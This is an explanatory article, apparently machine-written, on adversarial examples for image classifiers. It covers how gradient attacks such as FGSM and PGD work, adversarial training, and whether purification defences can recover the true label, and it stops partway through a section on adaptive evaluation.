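# Adversarial Examples and Whether Adversarial Perturbations Can Be Reversed

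## What adversarial examples are and how they are made

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model to which someone has made a small, deliberately chosen change so that the model gives a wrong answer. This change is called the perturbation. For example, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may label the altered copy an ostrich, even though a person sees no difference between the two. Most of the research concerns images, but the same thing happens with speech, radio and medical signals.

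Engineers have tried two broad ways of protecting a classifier. They can train it to resist altered inputs, or they can leave it unchanged and try to undo the perturbation before classifying the input. How well either works depends on what the attacker can do. The attacker uses essentially the same method that trains neural networks, but changes the picture instead of the network.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

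A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$ and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Researchers most often test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ holds 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

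Training sets the network's weights, written $\theta$. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes training as repeatedly lowering a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how far the output for $x$ is from the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Back-propagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule from the last layer back to the first.

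The chain rule can be used to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as well as the weights. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Ordinary training does not use these numbers. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to change the picture so that the loss goes up.

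### The attacker's budget

Without some limit the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. The standard definition therefore asks for the perturbation $\delta$ that does the most damage within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The altered image $x + \delta$ must also remain a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, count an attack as successful when it meets both limits and the highest-scoring class is no longer $y$. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack.

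For a deep network, nobody can be sure of having found $\delta^{*}$, because an attack may find a perturbation that does well while a better one exists. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates the network's robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is much harder to obtain.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation:

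$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_i |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a shift of up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A third measure, $\ell_0$, is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

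A perturbation can fit within the budget for one norm and exceed the budget for another. Croce and colleagues use an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for one of their CIFAR-10 tests. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8/255, but the resulting perturbation has a Euclidean length of 1.7, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Under the $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker can change a single value by 0.5, half its range, which exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

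These norms all approximate what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and use the norms because earlier work did. The definition also fails when the budget is too large. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no longer has a correct label.

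An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. A targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one.

### What the attacker knows

The definition above assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and weights and can compute $\nabla_x L$ directly. Black-box attackers have less access, and *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) sorts their attacks by the access they need. In a score-based attack, the attacker submits inputs and sees the class scores. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a surrogate classifier, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes the result also fools the real target.

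Adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made adversarial versions of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset for several classifiers and tested each set on all the others. Between two networks that differed only in the width of their hidden layers, the transferred images caused error rates of 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors on either network. Examples also transferred to networks trained on the other half of the training data. Although transfer is partial, it limits the protection gained by hiding a model's weights. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption on these grounds, because someone who can query a model can train a substitute and attack that.

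### From spam filters to the fast gradient sign method

People deliberately fooled classifiers before deep learning. Serban and colleagues trace the subject to 2004, when two groups of researchers defeated linear spam filters by altering the wording of messages, with no limit on how much they could change. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, put a distance limit on the change and extended the attack to non-linear classifiers. Their targets included detectors of malicious PDF files, which were easy to evade. These detectors give a file a positive score if it looks harmful, and the attack follows the gradient of that score downhill. Whenever a step leaves the permitted distance from the original file, the attack projects the file back to the edge. They also ran the attack against a surrogate, to represent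 an attacker who knows the type of classifier but does not have its weights or training data.

Szegedy and colleagues, working at the same time on image networks, introduced the term "adversarial example". They used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a hard-to-see perturbation for every network and every image they tried. In their best-known examples, AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, labelled unrelated altered pictures as ostriches.

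L-BFGS is slow, because it solves a new optimisation problem for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss near $x$ as if it were linear:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$$

The attacker wants the last term as large as possible while no value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Each value contributes separately to the sum, so the best choice for each is to move by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters:

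$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image forward through the network, computes the loss and back-propagates to the pixels to get the gradient. The attacker then multiplies the signs of the gradient by $\epsilon$, adds the result to the image and clips any value outside the valid range. This takes about as much computation as one training step. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A stronger maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 per pixel would be obvious in a photograph, but MNIST digits stay legible because they are nearly pure black and white. For ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in a thousand classes, they show an example where a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit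 image was enough to cause a misclassification.

### A linear example

The approximation behind FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, and a simple calculation shows why the attack is powerful. Suppose a classifier computes the score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image has 1,000 pixels, each weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a clean picture of a cat scores +0.4. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314, and no pixel is close enough to black or white for clipping to matter.

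The attacker lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one, by the full budget. One pixel changes the score by only 0.0314 × 0.02, about 0.0006. But all 1,000 changes push the same way, and together they come to

$$\epsilon \|w\|_1 = 0.0314 \times (1{,}000 \times 0.02) \approx 0.63$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the $\ell_1$ norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. The score drops from +0.4 to −0.23 and the answer becomes "dog".

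If the sign of each change is instead chosen at random, every pixel moves as far as before, but about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net shift is one pixel's contribution times the square root of 1,000, or about 0.02. Changing this image's classification would take a shift of about twenty standard deviations, which random noise is very unlikely to produce.

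The ratio of the aligned shift to the random one grows with the square root of the number of pixels. It is 32 here and nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues' central point is that the number of pixels affects how much a perturbation changes the score but not the perturbation's $\ell_\infty$ size. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen the same contrast between aligned and random changes in experiments. Their networks still classified 51% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise so heavy that the digits were barely legible, while aligned changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

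The choice of norm also matters in this example. The most damaging perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$ is parallel to the weight vector $w$ and shifts the score by $\epsilon \|w\|_2$. Here $\|w\|_2$ is 0.63, so a budget of 0.5 shifts the score by 0.32, and the classifier still labels the image a cat.

### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. A direction that raises the loss at $x$ may have stopped raising it well before the edge of the budget, and one long step cannot correct for that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. The update is

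$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point within $\epsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and then to the valid pixel range. For an $\ell_2$ budget it means shrinking the perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it has grown longer.
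4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps. A thorough attacker then starts again from other random points and keeps the best result.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255. They took seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test. Seven steps of that size can cross most of the permitted region, so the attack can change direction along the way.

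PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. From these experiments, they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD. This assumes that the gradients are informative, and a defence can make them uninformative by accident or design.

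Two other attacks are common in the field. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, using an objective based on the gap between logits. It succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail.

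AutoAttack runs four attacks because some attacks fail badly on some classifiers, while in the tests behind AutoAttack at least one of the four always worked well. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning, the third (FAB) searches for minimal perturbations, and the fourth (Square Attack) uses no gradients. Because the settings are fixed, researchers also aren't tempted to stop tuning an attack once a defence looks good. By 2022 the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

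### Adversarial training

An obvious defense is to train the network on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into training and cut their MNIST network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of FGSM examples wrong. As in the linear example, random noise hardly changes the score, so the network learns very little from it.

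Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its general form, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem of finding the worst perturbation for the current weights, while the trainer solves the outer problem of choosing weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm. In each round, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights as usual with the attacked images in place of the originals. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

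For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a closed form. The attack reduces the margin by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, so adversarial training favors weights whose absolute values have a small sum relative to the clean scores. The cat classifier above would need a clean score above 0.63, or smaller weights, to keep its answer under attack.

A deep network has no such formula, and the quality of the inner attack decides the result. When Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at their full budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Capacity mattered as well. Small networks under PGD training gave up and predicted the same class for everything, while wider ones learned. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD, performed as follows at a budget of 8/255:

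| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps, white-box | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images | 86.0% |

The network is more robust than the same architecture with ordinary training, but less accurate on clean images, where ordinary training reaches 95.2%. The white-box rows show that weak attacks overstate robustness, since a study that stopped at FGSM would have reported an accuracy ten points too high. The last row is the most misleading because examples made on an undefended copy lower the network's accuracy by barely one point, which a reader could mistake for near-immunity.

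### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues first described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of images, close to every natural image but hard to find by chance. Many researchers attributed these pockets to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear. The common building blocks of neural networks behave almost linearly because that makes them easy to train, and a nearly linear function of thousands of inputs has the same weakness as the cat classifier. Goodfellow's team also found evidence against the pockets. When they moved an MNIST digit steadily along the FGSM direction, the network gave wrong answers over a wide, unbroken stretch, and its logits changed almost linearly.

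Their account also offers a reason for transfer. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier one would fit to the same data, they share its weak directions. To test this, they took digits that fooled both a maxout network and a second classifier, and measured how often the two agreed on the wrong label. A linear softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial-basis-function network, whose units respond only near particular points and are far from linear, agreed 54.3% of the time. These results fit the hypothesis, though 54.3% agreement from such a non-linear model suggests that something else may also contribute to transfer.

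Later tests have produced evidence against the strict version of the claim. A network built from piecewise-linear units divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to compute where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. If the linear explanation were literally true, a clean image and its FGSM counterpart should lie in the same region. They did not, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation.

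That seems right for the assumption as stated, but FGSM needs only a weaker one: that the slope along a path keeps its sign, which can be true even if the path crosses many boundaries. Mądry and colleagues' results suggest that near-linearity in this weaker sense describes a network fairly well close to an image but poorly further away. At small budgets, FGSM and PGD find nearly the same examples. At larger budgets, the damaging perturbations move away from the initial gradient, and some even point against it.

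The cat classifier is fragile because it spreads its decision over a thousand faint cues, but the arithmetic doesn't explain why training should produce such weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues proposed that it does so because the faint cues predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label across the data, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. On this view, training that rewards accuracy alone will pick up many features that are useful but not robust. These are faint patterns that people overlook, that hold in both training and test images, and that an attacker can reverse with a tiny change.

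In their main experiment, they took training images, used PGD to push each one towards another class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat". Yet a new network trained only on this dataset classified unaltered test images far better than chance. It could only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns found in real images of cats. This also explains transfer, since separate networks trained on similar data will learn the same fragile patterns.

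Critics accept the experiment's results, but some question how widely they apply. In a published discussion of the paper the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled their target network but did not transfer to others. A new network trained on relabelled images of this kind learned almost nothing about the real classes, so some adversarial examples are simply flaws of one network. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that the fragile features are much less useful when a network learns without labels, for instance by contrastive learning, in which it learns to match altered copies of the same image. They take this as a sign that the features are shortcuts specific to supervised classification rather than properties of the objects in the pictures.

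The two accounts are compatible. Near-linearity explains how many negligible changes to the input add up to a large change in the score, and the features account explains why a trained network is sensitive in those particular directions. Neither account gives much support to the idea that a perturbation is just noise added to a picture. Random noise of the same size would hardly change the score, and at least some perturbations contain patterns that are statistically useful for classification.

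## What it would mean to reverse a perturbation

Subtracting the perturbation $\delta$ from an adversarial input would undo the attack, but the defender does not know $\delta$. Purification means changing an input at test time, before the classifier receives it, to remove a possible perturbation. Researchers who claim to reverse an attack may have recovered the original pixels, the features that the network computes from those pixels, or only the correct label.

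### Pixels, features and labels

Let $x$ be the clean image, $x' = x + \delta$ the attacked image, and $\hat{x}$ the purifier's output. Pixel recovery means $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ in some norm. Feature recovery means $\phi(\hat{x})$ is close to $\phi(x)$, where $\phi$ maps an image to the output of an inner layer, often the last one before the logits. Label recovery means only that the classifier returns the correct label $y$ for $\hat{x}$.

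Recovering the original pixels exactly would also achieve the other two, as long as the classifier was right about the clean image, but recovering them approximately might not. The attacked image is already a close approximation, within 8/255 of the original at every pixel, and the classifier still gets it wrong.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, encountered this problem when they trained an ordinary neural network denoiser on pairs of attacked and clean images to minimize the average pixel error. The classifier gave the denoised image the same label as the clean original only 42.8% of the time.

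A purifier can also restore the correct label while moving the pixels further from the original image. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, studied purifiers that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to turn noise into pictures. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images were an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.08 from the originals before purification and 3.64 after purification with one common type of diffusion model. The $\ell_\infty$ distance grew from 0.031 to 0.316, ten times the attacker's budget. A measure of perceived similarity also got worse, so the extra distance was not just a harmless shift of the picture. Yet two evaluations that they cite found that a leading purifier of this kind had a robust accuracy of about 46%, while an undefended network would score close to zero.

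Recovering features is a goal between recovering the pixels and recovering the label. If a purifier restores the features of the last layer before the logits, the label is restored too, even if the pixels are not. For someone defending a classifier, though, what matters is recovering the label, which is what robust accuracy measures.

Pixel recovery matters more in forensics, where an analyst wants to know what the attacker did. Gong and colleagues designed their method for this purpose. It estimates the perturbation by taking the difference between the attacked image and the denoised one, and they use this estimate to try to infer which parts of the picture the attacker was exploiting. To fix the 42.8% problem, they added a second term to the denoiser's training loss. This term penalises the denoiser when the classifier responds differently to the estimated clean image and the real one,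 or to the clean image plus the estimated perturbation and the real attacked image.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme on this kind of work called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) estimates perturbations with JPEG compression and another image-reconstruction method, in order to identify the algorithm behind an attack. The paper states that its goal is not to defend the model. An estimate can be good enough to identify the attack and still leave the classifier with the wrong answer.

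### Why the defender cannot run the attack backwards

The attacker changes the input to increase the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) explains that the defender can't reverse this by starting at $x'$ and decreasing the same loss, because the loss depends on the true label $y$, which the defender doesn't have and is using the classifier to predict.

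The defender could try replacing $y$ with the network's own answer. If the network classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, lowering the loss for "dog" makes the network more confident in its mistake. Raising that loss pushes the image away from "dog", which may restore the correct label, but doing the same to an unaltered picture of a dog is an attack on it. Gong and colleagues also considered attacking the image a second time, but objected that this needs extra assumptions and might not recover the true perturbation.

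Knowing the missing label can make an attack on the linear cat-and-dog classifier reversible, because the classifier's gradient is the same at every image. Suppose the defender knew that a picture showed a cat and that the attacker had used FGSM with the full budget of 8/255. The defender could then recover the original exactly by adding 8/255 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting 8/255 from every pixel with a negative one.

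Without the label, a defender can't tell how the picture got its score of about −0.23. It could be a cat that scored +0.4 until an attacker lowered its score by 0.63. It could also be a dog that scored −0.85 until an attacker raised its score by 0.63, which wasn't enough for the classifier to label it a cat. Or it could be a dog that scored −0.23 without any attack. If the defender assumes the picture is an attacked cat and adds 0.63 to the score, the classifier will label the cat correctly, but it will also label both dogs as cats.

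However, the defender has the whole image, not just the single-number score. The attacked cat and the attacked dog would have come from two different originals, $x' + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$ and $x' - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$, and perhaps only one of these looks like a natural photograph. A common assumption in machine learning, described by Serban and colleagues, gives some reason to hope so. It holds that most possible arrays of pixels are not meaningful images, and that the meaningful ones lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them.

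Purification defences build on this hope. They replace the loss that needs a label with one that the defender can compute from the input alone, which Mao and colleagues call natural supervision. If $L_s$ is such a loss, the defender looks for a correction

$$r^{*} = \arg\min_{\|r\|_p \le \epsilon_v} L_s(x' + r)$$

and classifies $x' + r^{*}$, where $\epsilon_v$ is the defender's own budget. This has the same form as the attack, with a minimum in place of the maximum and a different loss. Whether it recovers the label depends on whether a lower $L_s$ goes with a correct answer, which the formula does not guarantee.

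The person who made the adversarial example has none of these difficulties. Mao and colleagues mention earlier work on "reversible adversarial examples", whose makers design the perturbation so that they can remove it and recover the clean image. This is a separate subject despite the name, because a defender has to deal with a perturbation that somebody else designed.

### When no repair is possible

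Sometimes even a defender with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of natural images cannot recover the label. Suppose $x_1$ is a natural picture of a cat, $x_2$ is a natural picture of a dog, and the two lie within twice the budget of each other:

$$\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le 2\epsilon$$

Take the picture halfway between them, $m = (x_1 + x_2)/2$. Its distance from each is half the distance between the two:

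$$\|m - x_1\|_p = \|m - x_2\|_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_1 - x_2\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Every pixel value of $m$ lies between two valid values, so $m$ is a valid image. An attacker can therefore submit $m$ whether they start with the cat or the dog. The defender receives the same input in both cases, so any function of that input gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the two animals. Answering at random does not help, because a defender who says "cat" with probability $p$ is right about the cat with probability $p$ and about the dog with probability at most $1 - p$.

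The limit is much stricter for pixel recovery, because the two natural images don't need to belong to different classes. A photograph of a cat and a copy one brightness step lighter are both natural, and an attacker can turn either into the same input. Nobody could tell from that input which image the attacker started from, but the label is "cat" in both cases. This is another reason to judge a purifier by whether it recovers the correct label rather than the original pixels.

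Conversely, if natural images of different classes always lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, no attacked image can be within $\epsilon$ of natural images from two classes, so the attacked image determines the label.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four image datasets. For every training image they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and they did the same for every test image against the training set. The smallest distances were:

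| Dataset | Usual budget $\epsilon$ | $2\epsilon$ | Closest pair, training–training | Closest pair, test–training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance in the table is larger than $2\epsilon$. In CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 54 of the 255 brightness steps at some pixel, and perturbing both images toward each other could close only 16 of those steps. SVHN has the smallest margin, and its distance of 0.094 excludes three of the 73,257 training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, also had a handful of duplicate and noisy images.

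*OCCAM* (2024) reports similar results for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, under three norms and in the feature spaces of several networks. Among 40,000 Tiny ImageNet training images, only four were duplicates with different labels.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation of this kind is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose the classes lie at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, take the distance from the input to the nearest natural image of that class, divided by $r$:

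$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)}{r}$$

The classifier picks the class with the smallest value. For an unaltered cat, the value for "cat" is 0 and every other value is at least 2. A perturbation of size up to $r$ can change each of these distances by at most $r$, and so each value by at most 1. The value for "cat" is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the classifier still picks "cat", except for possible ties when the perturbation has size exactly $r$.

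The measurements describe samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so collecting more images could turn up closer pairs. Still, pairs too rare to appear in a test set can't do much to lower the robust accuracy on it. The measurements also depend on the norm. Two images are far apart under $\ell_\infty$ if even one pixel differs greatly, so the table describes only $\ell_\infty$ attackers.

The theorem also doesn't give a way to build the classifier, because it uses the distance to every natural image of a class, and a defender has only a training set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of those classes than to the other images of its own class. Copying the label of the nearest training image would then give the wrong answer.

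Knowing the separation doesn't seem to help much with training either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) trained classifiers to withstand corruptions of various sizes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the corruptions were less than a fifth of the size that separation alone would suggest.

On these datasets and at these budgets, the attacked picture almost always still contains enough information to determine the label, as expected when a person can still see a cat in it. The hard part is finding a function that recovers the label. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which produce networks that are either too sensitive to small changes in the input or generalise poorly from training images to test images.

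### A purifier and a classifier together make another classifier

Let $f$ be a purifier that always does the same thing to the same image, and let $g$ be the classifier behind it. Together they compute

$$h(x) = g(f(x))$$

which takes an image and returns a label. So $h$ is itself a classifier, and an attacker can look for adversarial examples of $h$ in the same way as for $g$, using the loss of the whole system. Showing that $f$ repairs images made to fool $g$ does not establish that $h$ is robust.

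Purification may still work, because the argument establishes only that $h$ is a classifier, and some classifiers have no adversarial examples within the budget. Yang and colleagues' theorem describes one that is also accurate. A purifier can increase or decrease the robustness of the combination.

In the linear example, a very simple purifier may or may not weaken the attack. Suppose it groups the 1,000 pixels into neighbouring pairs and replaces both pixels in each pair with their average. If the two weights in a pair have opposite signs, they cancel, and the pair no longer affects the score. If half the pairs are like this, the sum of the combined classifier's absolute weights falls from 20 to 10, and the largest shift an attack can cause in the score falls from 0.63 to 0.31.

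If the clean cat still scores +0.4 after averaging, the attack can only lower the score to about +0.09, and the answer remains "cat". But if the cancelled pairs carried half of the evidence for "cat", the clean score falls to +0.2 and the attack lowers it to −0.11, so the answer changes. The purifier removes half of the attacker's power in both cases, and the outcome depends on how much useful evidence it also removes.

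Many purifiers use random numbers, so the same image can come out differently each time. Fixing those numbers makes the purifier deterministic, and the earlier argument then applies. Yuezhang and Wei cite an evaluation in which fixing the randomness lowered the robust accuracy of diffusion purification from about 46%, as given above, to 16.8%. They conclude that part of the apparent protection came from randomness interfering with the attacker's gradients. They attribute the remaining gain to the purifier moving nearby images closer together before they reach the classifier.

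*PurSAMERE* (2026) tested its own purifier on CIFAR-10 in a similar way, using the same random seed for the defence and the attack, and reports 69.08% accuracy against a 20-step attack. That figure is an upper bound, and the defence's designers chose the attack. Researchers disagree about whether fixing the randomness is fair to a defence that would draw new random numbers each time, but it separates the purifier's effect from that of the randomness.

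### Stopping the attack without recovering the truth

A defence can prevent the attacker's chosen label every time without ever restoring the correct one. With a thousand classes, an image that no longer gets the attacker's label could still get any of 998 other wrong labels. Moving an image off the wrong label guarantees the right one only when there are two classes.

Research on backdoors, a different kind of attack, offers a particularly clear case. The attacker tampers with a network during training so that it behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. The network then assigns the input to the class the attacker chose. The flaw is in the network's weights, which an ordinary adversarial attack does not change, and the trigger can be a visible patch.

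In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the features that a backdoored encoder produced for images carrying a trigger of 50 × 50 pixels. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features for other programs to use. They borrowed a decoder from DeDe, an existing backdoor detector. The decoder receives part of an image together with the encoder's features, and uses them to reconstruct the rest. Chen and colleagues left both networks unchanged and adjusted only the features, step by step, to make the reconstruction more accurate. This needs no labels, so it is a form of natural supervision.

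They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With 100 steps of adjustment, the results were:

| Step size | Clean images classified correctly | Triggered images given their true class | Triggered images given the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 88.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 74.7% | 0.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 66.9% | 0.2% | 73.3% |
| 1.0 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 22.5% |
| 5.0 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

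No setting restored the true class of more than two of the 1,000 triggered images, and the settings that stopped the attack also ruined the features of clean images. The largest step size looks like a perfect defence only if judged by the last column alone. On two backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text, the best true-class accuracy was 1.7%.

The reconstruction loss may have had little to do with the correct features. *DEFUSE* (2026) found that the same type of decoder relies heavily on the visible parts of the image and largely ignores the encoder's features. In a test on small images of traffic signs, the decoder closely reproduced images with a very small trigger, even though the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. If a decoder can reconstruct an image well from bad features, improving the reconstruction does little to show what good features would be.

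Chen and colleagues had more success with their own defence, which uses a signal that carries more information about the content of the picture. It adjusts the suspect features to agree with those that two clean, independently trained encoders compute from the same image. Averaged over seven backdoor attacks on image-only encoders, this raised true-class accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%, with no loss of accuracy on clean ones. That result depends on the reference encoders being trustworthy. In a separate test with four references, true-class accuracy was zero when the attacker had also backdoored all of them.

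## How a purification defence is tested

Since a purifier $f$ and the classifier $g$ behind it act as a single classifier $h$, a test of the defence has to measure the robust accuracy of $h$. Researchers who propose purifiers have often used an easier test, in which they attack $g$ alone, pass the resulting images through $f$, and count how many $g$ then classifies correctly. This measures how well the defence works against an attacker who does not know it exists.

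A proper test needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses this term for an attack designed after seeing the complete defence. The attacker may use any method that fits the budget and the knowledge of the system stated in the threat model.

### Why attacking the static model is not enough

The linear cat-and-dog classifier shows how misleading the easier test can be. The clean cat scores +0.4, and an attacker who uses the full budget of 8/255 can lower this to −0.23. An attack that minimises the perturbation stops as soon as the classification changes, say at −0.01. A "purifier" that just moves every pixel up or down by 8/255 at random typically shifts the score by 0.02 in either direction, which is enough to push about three in ten images that score −0.01 back above zero.

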